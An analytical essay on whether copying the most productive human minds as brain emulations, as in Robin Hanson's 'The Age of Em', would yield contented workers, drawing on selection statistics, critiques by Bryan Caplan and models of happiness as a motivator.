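# Would Selecting Emulated Workers for Productivity Also Select for Contentment?

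## Emulated workers and the claim that they would be content

A whole brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and enlarged in 2018), the economist Robin Hanson considers how emulations would change work and wages. He expects them to take over nearly all paid work, and he expects competition among them to push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them. He also expects them to be happier than people are today.

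Hanson offers the book as a forecast, and said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he was describing a likely world, not advocating it. The claim about happiness still matters a good deal to how we judge that world, because a future with billions of very poor workers would be grim if they were miserable but much better if they were glad to exist.

### How an emulation would come about

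Hanson defines an emulation as a computer model of a particular human brain. Its makers scan the brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a model that processes signals in the same way. The model is good enough when it responds to the world much as the original human would. Building it takes good models of brain cells but no theory of how the cells add up to a mind. Hanson infers that engineers could copy such a mind and run it faster or slower, but without that theory they could not redesign it. They could make only small tweaks, such as a drug might make in a brain, so emulations would keep roughly human motives and moods.

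The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) records that no method has yet captured the individual signals of over 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, although models of a small worm now reproduce some of its behaviours. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map is not a working copy, and Mineault (2026) stressed a few days later in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly.

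Any claim about an emulation's contentment assumes that it feels something. Hanson makes that assumption openly in the book's *Introduction*, where he writes that ems "think and feel like humans" and can be happy or sad, eager or tired, proud or ashamed. He leaves the question of whether an emulation is conscious to other writers. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson only pretends to stay out of the philosophy of mind, since the whole book treats ems as no less human than its readers. According to Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan does not think robots can be conscious.

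Emulated workers could be content only if they can feel, as Hanson holds and Caplan denies. If Hanson is right, a copy faithful enough to feel as its original felt should also respond to work, praise, boredom and hardship as people do, so evidence about human workers would also be evidence about emulated ones.

### Why pay would fall to the cost of running the worker

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages sink to bare subsistence. He has been wrong about humans for the last two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, but creating another emulation takes only an available computer, and the copy starts with all the skill and experience of the original. Caplan dislikes much of the book but accepts this argument. In a separate Econlib post, he called the Malthusian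 model a colossal failure for biological humans that "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software.

Copying can push an emulation's wages down to the cost of running it. Suppose, for illustration, that running an emulation costs $10 for each hour it experiences, including hardware, energy, cooling and space, or $240 for a full day. A bookkeeper emulation that works 12 hours a day at $40 an hour earns $480, which leaves a surplus of $240. It can therefore borrow money to copy itself and repay the loan from the copy's wages, or an investor can propose the same arrangement. As the copies multiply, they charge less to attract customers, and pay falls. Copying continues even when pay has fallen to $25 an hour, because a new copy still earns more than it costs. It stops when pay reaches about $20 an hour, because 12 hours of work then just cover 24 hours of running costs.

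Competition can lower the price further by reducing the hours of rest. Hanson expects most work to be done by what he calls spurs, copies that begin at the start of a workday and end, or retire to a very slow speed, when the task is done, so they don't need an evening off. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but it loses whatever the spur would have learned from the job.

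Hanson's argument requires that enough emulations be willing to be copied at the going wage, and that they not band together to keep wages up. A few willing emulations are enough, as he argued in Extropy (1994), because their copies can fill a whole profession. Governments could also stop the process by restricting copying, but he thinks this would take strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Anyone who thinks such coordination is likely has reason to doubt the predicted poverty, and with it most of the scenario.

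Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 humans have been scanned and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of subsistence, meaning the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. In Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016), the reviewer asked whether he meant 50% above subsistence or 1%. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied under the review with a guess that 10% would be typical, with variation between individuals. For the bookkeeper, 10% means about $2 an hour to spend on anything beyond staying in existence. The two estimates need not conflict, since a good part of the factor of four may be the cost of the worker's hours of rest.

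Cheap copying would not only make emulated workers poor but also determine whose minds they have, which matters more for contentment than the exact wage. Today a brilliant lawyer earns far more than a mediocre one because brilliant lawyers are scarce. Copies of the two would need the same hardware, so employers would have no reason to hire the mediocre one, and the premium for talent would mostly disappear. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive originals, whose ability and drive he compares with those of billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. This selection would be narrower than in any previous labour market.

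### Poor, but not hungry

Emulations are "poor" in the sense that their income covers little beyond the computer that runs them, electricity and cooling, so they have to spend most of their time earning. In Hanson's account, they work hard for half or more of their waking hours, perhaps 12 hours in a day as they experience it.

Hanson argues that ems need not suffer most of what makes poverty wretched for human beings, which he lists as hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime and sudden death. Most ems would live in very beautiful and comfortable virtual surroundings, where illness and cold occur only if somebody adds them. Simulating a warm room or a good dinner presumably takes little computation compared with simulating the brain that enjoys it. In the passages that Caplan quotes, Hanson adds that most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, since machines would do the dull ones,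 and that being poor would carry less shame than it does now, because nearly everyone would be poor. A worker who could no longer compete might also retire for good by running more slowly. This is affordable because the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of the speed, an hour on the clock costs a thousandth as much.

The reviewer at Bayesian Investor found most of these ems comfortable enough that one could as well call them rich people with high living expenses. That is partly right, but the words "need not" in Hanson's list establish only that comfort would be cheap to provide. Whoever controls the hardware might still not provide it. Some features of poverty also remain. Ems have little free time and little margin for a bad month, and they exist only as long as someone pays to run them.

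### Why Hanson expects them to be happy

Hanson evaluates the em era in a chapter called *Choices*, which includes a section on quality of life. He first cites a survey about possible societies in 2050, in which people cared mainly about how warm and moral the inhabitants would be, and hardly at all about their pleasure, wealth or poverty. He thinks the em world does well by that standard, and also by a utilitarian one, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. The reason he gives in his summary of the chapter is that "productive people are happier".

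Hanson applies the same reasoning throughout the rest of the book. He collected dozens of studies of the traits associated with high productivity in today's workers, and he expects competition to select people who have those traits. His ems therefore tend to be conscientious, extraverted, agreeable, gritty and not neurotic. They are workaholics who love their jobs. They remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for, so they feel more grateful to exist than people do now. When an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its team may go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it.

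Hanson needs three premises to get from "productive people are happier" to the conclusion that a workforce on subsistence pay would be content. Each premise could be false while the others are true.

- The temperament premise: the most productive people are happier by disposition, so that copying them copies a happy disposition.
- The good-mood premise: feeling good itself raises output, so that competition preserves it.
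- The harmless-poverty premise: poverty does little damage to well-being when it brings no physical hardship.

The temperament premise is about people as they are when scanned. It would fail if productive people were happy mainly because of what productivity brings them today, such as money, admiration and a free choice of work, since a brain scan would not copy those things. It would also fail if employers preferred a different sort of person. Caplan thinks they would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias that both men expect competition to select the most productive combination of people, tweaks, training and working habits, so the best evidence is the most productive people alive now or known from history. He said the ones he knows are nothing like robots and asked Caplan to name workers who were.

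The good-mood premise is about what happens after the scan. A happy original does not guarantee a happy copy a thousand versions later, because the copy or its owners can try out tweaks, schedules and ways of training, and keep whatever increases output. If a slightly more cheerful bookkeeper gets through 2% more accounts, that version spreads, but so would a slightly more anxious one that did the same. Restoring a depressed worker from an earlier copy fits this pattern because it removes misery in a case where misery is bad for business.

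A rival to the good-mood premise is that suffering can raise output too. Fear of failure keeps people working, and so does ambition that no success satisfies. Caplan asks why the owners of ems would not use threats of pain to drive them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has doubted whether the most efficient minds would enjoy their work. Hanson himself expects the fiercer competition of the em world to bring more punishment on the job than workers face today, which fits poorly with his cheerful picture. Both premises can be true, since enthusiasm may help in some tasks and dread in others. Selection would then favor the mixture that yields the most work per dollar. Mood may also make almost no difference to output, in which case selection would neither protect nor spoil a good mood.

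Even if a worker is productive because it is cheerful, the argument still depends on the premise that poverty would be harmless, because a bad enough life can wear down a cheerful temperament. Human poverty usually brings hunger, illness, insecurity and long hours. Hanson's scenario removes hunger and illness but keeps the long hours, so supporting the premise requires evidence on how much each of these hardships contributes to poor people's unhappiness.

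### Four measures and one worker

"Happier" can mean at least four things, and Hanson's claims touch on all of them. His prediction that ems will be "good-moody" is about mood, how pleasant or unpleasant experience feels from moment to moment. His statement that to most ems "it seems good to be an em" is closer to life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, which surveys usually record on a scale from 0 to 10. Loving one's job is close to what psychologists call engagement, meaning energy for one's work, dedication to it and absorption in it. The utilitarian standard in his chapter on choices concerns whether a life is worth living, meaning better for the one who lives it than no life at all.

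Feeling happy and being satisfied with one's life do not always go together in ordinary people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in The Deep Dish, concluded that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads "in completely different directions" from making themselves happy. People have long disagreed about which of the two to care about. Brookings' *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2016) presents this to policymakers as a choice between Jeremy Bentham, who counted pleasures and pains, and Aristotle, who thought happiness lay in living well as a whole.

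Ines is an invented example of an emulation, copied from a gifted tax lawyer, who works 12 hours a day. Her mood is poor. If a device asked her at random moments how she felt, she would usually say she felt tense, because she is afraid of missing something in the file. She scores near the top on a questionnaire about engagement, since she is energetic, devoted to the work, and so absorbed in it that she forgets the time. Asked to rate her life from 0 to 10, she thinks of the cases she has won and a fine holiday last month, and says 8. She has no doubt that her life is worth living. An Aristotelian might well agree because of her skill and achievement, but someone who adds up her hours as Bentham would may find more strain than pleasure in them.

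Copying widens the gap between life satisfaction and mood. Suppose Ines splits off a thousand spurs on Monday morning, and each works through one tense day and then ends. All of them remember the holiday and would rate their lives at 8 if asked, so a survey of life satisfaction would show a thousand contented workers. A tally of mood would show a thousand days of strain and a single week on the beach, which ended before any of the spurs existed. Hanson expects that at any moment most ems would be spurs, and most would remember plenty of recent leisure.

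A tweak could also move the measures in opposite directions. For example, removing Ines's fear of mistakes would make her days pleasant, but she would check each file once instead of three times, and her clients would gradually move to a rival who still worries. In a competitive market, the calm version of Ines would not last. The version that replaced it would be in a much worse mood, but it would still be engaged in its work and would still answer 8.

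Much of the research on productive workers measures engagement or satisfaction, because a questionnaire is cheaper than using a device to ask people how they feel throughout the day. A finding that the best workers are the most engaged would support Hanson's remark that ems love their jobs, but it would not show how they feel from hour to hour.

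## How selecting for output would shift happiness: the statistics

People who breed animals or plants for one trait usually change other traits too. A breeder who breeds only the heaviest shrimp also gets longer shrimp, because heavy shrimp tend to be long. Breeders call the change in the second trait a correlated response. Similarly, if employers copied only the most productive human minds, and productive people tend to be happier by temperament, as Hanson supposes, the copies would be happier than people in general, even if no employer cared about happiness.

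How much happiness would shift depends on how hard employers select for output and how strongly the two traits are correlated. According to *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, the response in the second trait equals the response in the selected trait multiplied by the genetic correlation between them. A correlation near zero should therefore produce almost no response, and *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* found that the survival of farmed prawns hardly changed when breeders selected them for growth.

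### The top thousand of eight billion

To apply the formula to people, we can measure productivity and happiness in standard deviations from the human average. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% lie within two. The correlation between the traits, r, is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose that the traits are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average happiness changes in a straight line as productivity rises. People with a productivity of p then have an average happiness of r × p. If the people whom employers select have an average productivity of i, their average happiness is

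r × i

and individuals vary around it with a standard deviation of about √(1 − r²).

The 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people are one in 8 million. If productivity follows a bell curve, they all lie at least 5.16 standard deviations above the average, and their own average, i, is about 5.3 standard deviations above it. By comparison, a breeder who keeps the best 5% of apple trees gets an i of 2.06, according to *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*.

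| Correlation between productivity and happiness (r) | Average happiness of the selected, relative to today's human average | Share of the selected who are less happy than today's average human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 standard deviations above | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 above | 30% |
| 0 | equal | 50% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 below | 70% |

Selection this strong turns a weak correlation into a noticeable shift. A correlation of 0.1 between happiness and output would make the selected workers half a standard deviation happier than average, and a correlation of −0.1 would make them half a standard deviation less happy. A manager with fifty employees could not detect either correlation. Hanson's argument therefore needs good evidence that the correlation is positive among the kind of people employers would copy.

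The figure of 5.3 is probably too high, since nobody will test 8 billion people. Hanson's chapter summaries describe the first scans as destructive, so the first originals would have to be people willing to give up their bodies, and employers would have to choose them by their careers so far. If employers chose 1,000 people from a million serious candidates, i would be about 3.4. With r = 0.3, those chosen would on average be 1.0 standard deviation happier than the average candidate, instead of 1.6.

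Mistakes in judging productivity reduce the shift further. The pig breeders' formula accounts for this by multiplying the strength of selection by the accuracy of the breeder's estimate. If employers' estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with true productivity, an i of 5.3 would yield workers whose true productivity was 3.7 standard deviations above average and, with r = 0.3, whose happiness was 1.1 above. But accuracy should improve after scanning. Caplan points out that an employer could make a few dozen copies of a mind, give them strong incentives and see what they achieve. Employers could then drop the originals who had merely been lucky in their careers.

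The answer also depends on which kind of happiness r refers to. Suppose productivity correlates with life satisfaction at 0.3, life satisfaction correlates with mood at 0.5, and productivity has no other connection with mood. Productivity then correlates with mood at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The selected workers would be 1.6 standard deviations above average in life satisfaction but only 0.8 above average in mood.

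### A small number of minds, copied many times

Hanson expects each original to have perhaps billions or trillions of copies, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. If r is 0.3, about 50 of 1,000 originals would be less happy than the average human. With a billion copies of each, there would be about 50 billion such workers.

With 1,000 originals, chance differences in temperament mostly cancel out, so the average should be close to the predicted one. They may not cancel out if a few originals do most of the work. Suppose r is 0.1 and ten originals, who are not systematically happier or sadder than the rest, do nearly all the work. The chance that these ten are on average less happy than ordinary people is about 4.5%. If copies of one original take over a whole profession, the chance that they are less happy than ordinary people is 30%. Every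 accountant, for example, might then have the same gloomy temperament, whereas human accountants vary in temperament.

### Happier than average, and happy

The calculation compares the selected workers with today's average human, so we need to know how the average human feels to infer how the workers feel. Bostrom, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of mood find an average of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both averages are above the midpoint of their scales, which supports Hanson's argument, because workers who are happier than average would then usually be happy.

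Suppose, for illustration, that the neutral point, where pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance, is one standard deviation below today's average. About 16% of people would then be below neutral. Among the selected originals, fewer than 1% would be below it with r = 0.3, and about 6% with r = 0.1. With r = −0.1, about 32% would be below it, twice today's share.

These percentages assume that the workers live as people do now. If long hours and insecurity lowered every emulation's mood by two standard deviations, the workers selected with r = 0.3 would average 0.4 standard deviations below today's human average, which is still above neutral. Those selected with r = 0.1 would average 1.5 below it, and most of them would feel more bad than good. Whether selection leaves workers content therefore depends on both r and how bad their conditions are.

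Bostrom warns against predicting emulations' moods from their living conditions, because their owners could adjust those moods directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The same warning applies to predictions from the originals' temperaments, so Hanson also needs the good-mood premise.

### Does the correlation hold among the most productive people?

In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, observes that the people who are most extreme in one trait are seldom the most extreme in another, even when the two traits are correlated. The average height in the NBA is about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA. He attributes this to the other traits that matter in basketball, such as agility and coordination. Only a handful of people are extremely tall, and they are likely to be ordinary in these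 other respects. Many more people are merely very tall, so some of them will also be unusually agile, and those people make the best players.

The formula in the worked example already accounts for this effect. When r is 0.3, people who are 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity are, on average, only 1.6 above the mean in happiness. The most productive thousand people would include few or none of the happiest thousand, but they would still be happier than most people.

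Thrasymachus also considers another explanation, "too much of a good thing", which would be more damaging to Hanson's argument. Height may help a basketball player only up to a point, beyond which the loss of agility outweighs the benefit. Similarly, cheerful lawyers might do better than miserable ones, while the very best lawyers are slightly anxious people who reread everything. The positive correlation across all lawyers would then wrongly suggest that the few whom employers want to copy are especially cheerful. Thrasymachus guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but doubts that they explain most cases in which the extremes diverge.

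Studies of ability and pay disagree about the shape of the relationship at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test taken for military service. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, ability rises with pay overall but "plateaus at a modest level of +1 standard deviation" above €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners even scored slightly lower than the group just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead reports that the relationship becomes steeper near the top. Test scores and wages are fairly easy to measure, so if their relationship is disputed, nobody should be confident about happiness among the most productive thousand people on Earth. If happiness stopped rising once productivity reached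 two standard deviations above average, a slope of 0.3 up to that point would make the selected workers 0.6 standard deviations happier than average, instead of the 1.6 expected if the slope continued.

The assumption of a bell curve could also fail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies very strong selection on the sum of two independent quantities when the selector cares about only one of them. Here, the sum would be productivity, and the two quantities would be a happy temperament and everything else that makes a person productive, such as talent and stamina. If extreme values of "everything else" are as rare as on a bell curve, stronger selection keeps raising happiness. If they are much more common than that, and more common than extremely happy temperaments, selection raises happiness at first, but the gain then shrinks and finally disappears, because employers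 would be choosing people with extreme talent whose temperaments are no happier than average.

This might apply to programmers or inventors, if a few of them produce many times as much as a good colleague. But the theorem describes what happens as selection becomes stronger without limit, and selecting one person in 8 million may not be strong enough to remove the gain. In this model, selection also can't make the workers less happy than average. That result depends on assuming that the two quantities are independent, which a commenter under the post called implausible. If great talent tends to come with a troubled mind, strong selection could make the workers less happy than average.

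These difficulties also affect the interpretation of studies of outstanding people. In the example with r = 0.3, the correlation between happiness and productivity *within* the chosen thousand is only about 0.06, because they are all nearly equally productive. A researcher who studied only them would probably find no connection, even though selection had made the group much happier than average. A study of exceptional workers therefore needs to compare them with ordinary people.

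### Three reasons why productive people might be happier

A real correlation may not carry over to the copies. Breeders face this problem because an animal passes on its genes but not the good feeding that made it large. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports an observed correlation of 0.05 between body weight and condition factor, an index of how heavy a shrimp is for its length, but a genetic correlation of −0.63. Selecting for weight should therefore lower the condition factor, though breeders could not tell this from the observed correlation.

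An emulation would inherit more from its original than a shrimp does from its parents, because a scan copies habits, skills and memories as well as inborn temperament. It would not copy salary, health or reputation. The relevant correlation is therefore between productivity and the part of happiness that is copied with the brain. Three explanations of why productive people are happier lead to quite different predictions about their copies.

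**Temperament raises output.** Hanson's argument needs this explanation. Cheerful people may have more energy, recover faster from setbacks or get more help from colleagues. If so, copying a productive person copies one of the causes of their productivity, and the whole correlation carries over. The good-mood premise would hold too, so competition would tend to preserve the cheerful temperament afterwards.

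**Success brings rewards.** Productive people may be happier because they earn more, have more freedom at work and are admired. Ines, the invented tax lawyer, might be cheerful before her scan because she is well paid and can turn down tedious clients. Her copies would remember this life but would earn only subsistence pay, so they could not afford to turn work away. They would not stand out either, since nearly every lawyer they met would be as good as they were.

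If rewards explained the whole correlation of 0.3, the originals would be 1.6 standard deviations happier than average on the day they were scanned, but their copies would have no lasting advantage. The competition that led employers to choose these people would also remove the rewards that had made them happy. The copies could be less happy than people who had never been successful, because they would remember what they had lost. Some rewards, such as pride in a skill or enjoyment in using it, might survive and preserve part of the effect, but money and rank would be lost because they depend on being better than the competition.

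**A third trait raises both output and happiness.** Healthy people may work better and feel better, and so may people low in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, angry or sad. In this case, selecting for output would also select for happiness only if a scan copies the trait. It would copy low neuroticism, so the copies would keep the happiness that came with it. Good physical health would not give the selected workers any advantage, because no emulation has a body that can fall ill. Freedom from illness should make all emulations happier than sick people, however productive their originals were.

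Happiness is also less protected against later changes if a third trait causes both happiness and high output than if cheerfulness itself raises output. Suppose steady concentration makes people both productive and happy. A tweak that kept the concentration but removed the happiness would not lower output, so competition would not eliminate the tweak.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Suppose that an observed correlation of 0.3 consists of 0.1 from temperament, 0.1 from the rewards of success and 0.1 from physical health. Only the part from temperament would carry over to the copies. They would be 0.5 standard deviations happier than the average human, rather than 1.6, and about 30% of them would be less happy than average. Using the full correlation would therefore overstate the effect of copying threefold, even if a survey had measured it perfectly. To predict how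 happy the copies would be, researchers would have to follow people before and after they succeeded, or change their moods and measure their output.

### If employers also choose docile people

Employers care about more than output, and selecting for other traits may also change happiness. Caplan expects them to look for obedience. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because the owner does not have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. He expects most emulations to be slaves in effect and compares them to farm animals "bred for docility". In *Hanson's Predictions*, he writes that such workers would identify with their owners' interests and would be disturbed by doing a bad job for their creators, not by the events of their own lives.

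In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson concedes that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and more devoted to work than people are today. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognizably human. But he rejects the extreme version of this claim, and in *Alexander on Age of Em* he argues that many apparent distractions are useful at work. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and people who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Imagine A Mars Boom* added that a docile worker is less likely to tell the boss that a decision is wrong. In the post itself, Hanson argues that the best people would be much less willing to volunteer if they expected to become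 slaves.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, remarked that employers give up little selection power by requiring a trait that many people have. Suppose docility is unrelated to productivity and half of all people are docile enough. Employers could then choose their thousand from 4 billion people instead of 8 billion, and i would fall only from 5.3 to 5.2. If they insisted on the most docile person in every thousand, they would have 8 million candidates, and i would fall to 3.9. Employers could therefore select cooperative workers while losing little productivity, but "robot-like" ones would be much less productive than the best people available. Caplan has to show that the savings on supervision outweigh that loss. They might in routine work, but are less likely to in jobs that need initiative.

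How docility would affect happiness depends on the correlation between the two, which neither man estimates. With r = 0.3 between happiness and productivity, the very docile workers would be 1.2 standard deviations happier than average because of their productivity alone. A correlation of 0.1 between docility and happiness would raise that figure to 1.5, and a correlation of −0.1 would lower it to 0.8. Even at 1.5, they would be slightly less happy than workers whom employers had selected for output alone.

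Productivity and contentment could plausibly be correlated either positively or negatively. A person who does not mind taking orders should feel less frustration in a job that requires it, and someone who wants little personal life loses less by working 12 hours a day. If Caplan is right that docile workers care mainly about doing their jobs well, a competent one might be content most of the time. But Caplan himself thinks emulations' lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, although he doubts they would be.

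People who do not complain may be content, but they may also be stoical, timid or used to being ignored. An employer selecting for quiet workers has no reason to distinguish between these groups. Docility would also weaken an ordinary protection against bad treatment, because unhappy workers cost their employer money when they argue, slow down or leave. If workers did none of these things, an employer could lengthen their hours or cut their rest at little cost. Docile workers might therefore have more contented temperaments than other people and still be in a worse mood, because employers would have less reason to treat them well.

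## Whether pleasure or pain is the better motivator

According to a common theory in biology and economics, feelings are signals that steer behaviour. Pain makes an animal pull its foot off a thorn, hunger sends it out to look for food, and the pleasure of eating brings it back to the same place. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue that natural selection shaped all human emotions, including happiness, "for the sole purpose of altering individuals' behavior" in ways that helped our ancestors out-reproduce their rivals.

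If they are right, the good-mood premise is a claim about motivation. Competition would keep emulated workers cheerful only if pleasant feelings steered them towards profitable work at least as well as unpleasant feelings do. The theory does not settle which kind of feeling steers better, but economists and computer scientists have built models that partly answer the question.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

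*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as an instrument for comparing possible actions and asks what kind of instrument evolution would favour. The 2005 draft gives the example of a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit. How much she finds depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. Each amount of fruit gives her a certain level of happiness, and she picks the place with the highest expected happiness.

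Her brain has two limits. Her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and she cannot distinguish two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. Without the second limit, any happiness that rises with the amount of fruit would guide her perfectly, but with both limits, it matters where happiness rises most steeply. Suppose her happiness rises evenly from 0 when she finds nothing to 1 when she finds a thousand fruits, and she must choose between a valley that yields about 50 and one that yields about 52. Their expected happiness differs by only 0.002, so she may well go to the wrong valley. She would choose better if nearly all the rise in happiness came at around 50 fruits.

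Rayo and Becker prove that the best design is a single step, in which the hunter gets full happiness if she reaches a threshold and the minimum if she falls short. When her perception is nearly perfect, the threshold is the amount she could expect to find by making the best possible choice. They compare this to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark to make small differences in brightness visible.

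The threshold has to move when her prospects change. If this season's luck carries over into the next, her last harvest is the best guide to what she can achieve, so she is happy only when she beats it. If good weather helps everybody, her neighbours' average harvest is the better guide. This rule explains both habituation and envy. It also implies that she gets used to having richer neighbours, because in the long run her happiness depends on whether her harvest has grown by more than theirs. Once she is choosing as well as she can, only luck determines whether she passes the threshold, and her expected happiness is the same every season, however rich she has become.

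Copies of Ines, the invented tax lawyer, would work among lawyers about as good as themselves. If their thresholds moved to what such a lawyer can expect to achieve, and good luck were as common as bad, the copies would pass their thresholds about half the time. Mediocre lawyers among mediocre colleagues would pass theirs just as often. This weakens both the argument that talented workers will be happy because they succeed and the argument that poor workers will be miserable because they are poor. Surveys are needed to find out how fully people adapt in practice.

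The model does not determine the general level of happiness. Rayo and Becker set the lowest and highest levels at 0 and 1 for convenience, but any other pair would give the same result. A hunter who alternated between misery (−1) and indifference (0) would find as much fruit as one who alternated between pleasure (1) and greater pleasure (2). In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose that moods far from some intermediate level harm the body. Average happiness then settles at that level, but the model still doesn't determine whether that level feels good.

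### Why dissatisfied learners do well

Rayo and Becker's hunter already knows what each choice is likely to bring, but an animal or a worker usually has to learn this by experience, and dissatisfaction may help. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) studies this question using reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

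Their agents moved around a grid of 49 squares. One square held food worth 1 point for every step an agent spent there, most squares were worth nothing, and a few held poison. An agent's reward could depend on the food itself, on the food minus what the agent had come to expect on that square, or on the food minus a fixed aspiration level. The second resembles habituation and the third resembles comparison with others. The researchers treated the reward as the agent's happiness at that moment, and tried 1,330 mixtures of the three to find which led agents to gather the most food.

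When the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, agents rewarded only by comparison with an aspiration level of 0.9 gathered 2,097 points on average, against 1,322 for agents rewarded by the food alone. An empty square fell below the aspiration level, so it gave the first group a negative reward, and they moved on to squares they had not tried. Agents rewarded by the food alone got no reward from an empty square and often returned to it.

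The gap widened when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents rewarded by the food alone gathered 840 points, and agents with both comparison and habituation gathered 2,846. The food-only agents, which were the contented ones, had come to value the old spot so highly that they stayed there long after the food had gone.

The most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but gathered little food, and agents with very high ones were miserable and did badly too. In another experiment, the agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The most successful agents there raised their aspirations at every step, so they felt worse and worse as they earned more.

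This is evidence against the good-mood premise, but only for work that involves a lot of searching. When all ten options were nearly equally good, comparison made the agents unhappy without improving their results. When the payoffs differed more but stayed stable, a standard algorithm that has no aspiration level and tracks its uncertainty about each option did better than any of the dissatisfied agents. Dubey and his colleagues also warn that their definition of happiness is very simple and blurs the difference between wanting and liking.

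An emulated bookkeeper needs to search less than these agents because each new copy is already trained. Dissatisfaction would be more useful to an inventor, or to a trader whose methods stop working every few months.

### A constant that changes no choice

Both models suggest that the differences between feelings do the steering. Reinforcement learning allows a simple proof of this. Suppose a worker's job never ends, and the worker values each course of action by adding up the rewards it will bring. A reward one hour away counts for a fraction γ of an immediate one, a reward two hours away counts for γ², and so on. This fraction, which is less than 1, is called the discount factor. The value of a course of action is

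V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward in the present hour, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. Now suppose a tweak adds the same amount, c, to every reward. The new value is

V + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = V + c/(1 − γ)

The extra term is the same whatever the worker does, so it raises or lowers every option by the same amount and doesn't change which one is best.

For example, a bookkeeper might have a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, so c/(1 − γ) equals 10c. The bookkeeper enjoys getting the accounts right, so checking them carefully feels like 3 points an hour, while skimming them feels like 2.

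| Course of action | Value with no tweak | Value if every hour feels 5 points better | Value if every hour feels 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 30 | 80 | −20 |
| Skim | 20 | 70 | −30 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If quitting is impossible, the bookkeeper checks carefully in all three cases, because careful checking is always worth 10 points more than skimming. An employer who looked only at the accounts could not tell the delighted bookkeeper from the wretched one. Selection on behaviour would therefore not change the hedonic baseline, the level around which moods vary.

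The grid agents are another example. Dubey and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the food square is worth 100 to an agent rewarded by the food alone. For an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95, staying is worth only 5, because subtracting 0.95 from every reward lowers the value by 95, but both agents stay on the square.

The result changes in the last row of the table, where the bookkeeper can quit and quitting is worth zero. The delighted and ordinary bookkeepers keep working, but the wretched one leaves. The constant now matters because it applies to every hour of work but not to what follows quitting. An employer who wants to keep this bookkeeper has to make careful work feel better than quitting.

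That protection only keeps the bookkeeper's hours slightly above zero, at 0.1 points for instance, and gives the employer no reason to improve them further. It also works only if quitting ends the bad mood. A worker who would feel just as bad in retirement would gain nothing by leaving. A worker who dreads coming to an end may value quitting at −50 and therefore stay in a job worth −20. Employers who wanted cheap and reliable workers might well prefer to copy that one, so selection could favor workers who want to go on living without enjoying it.

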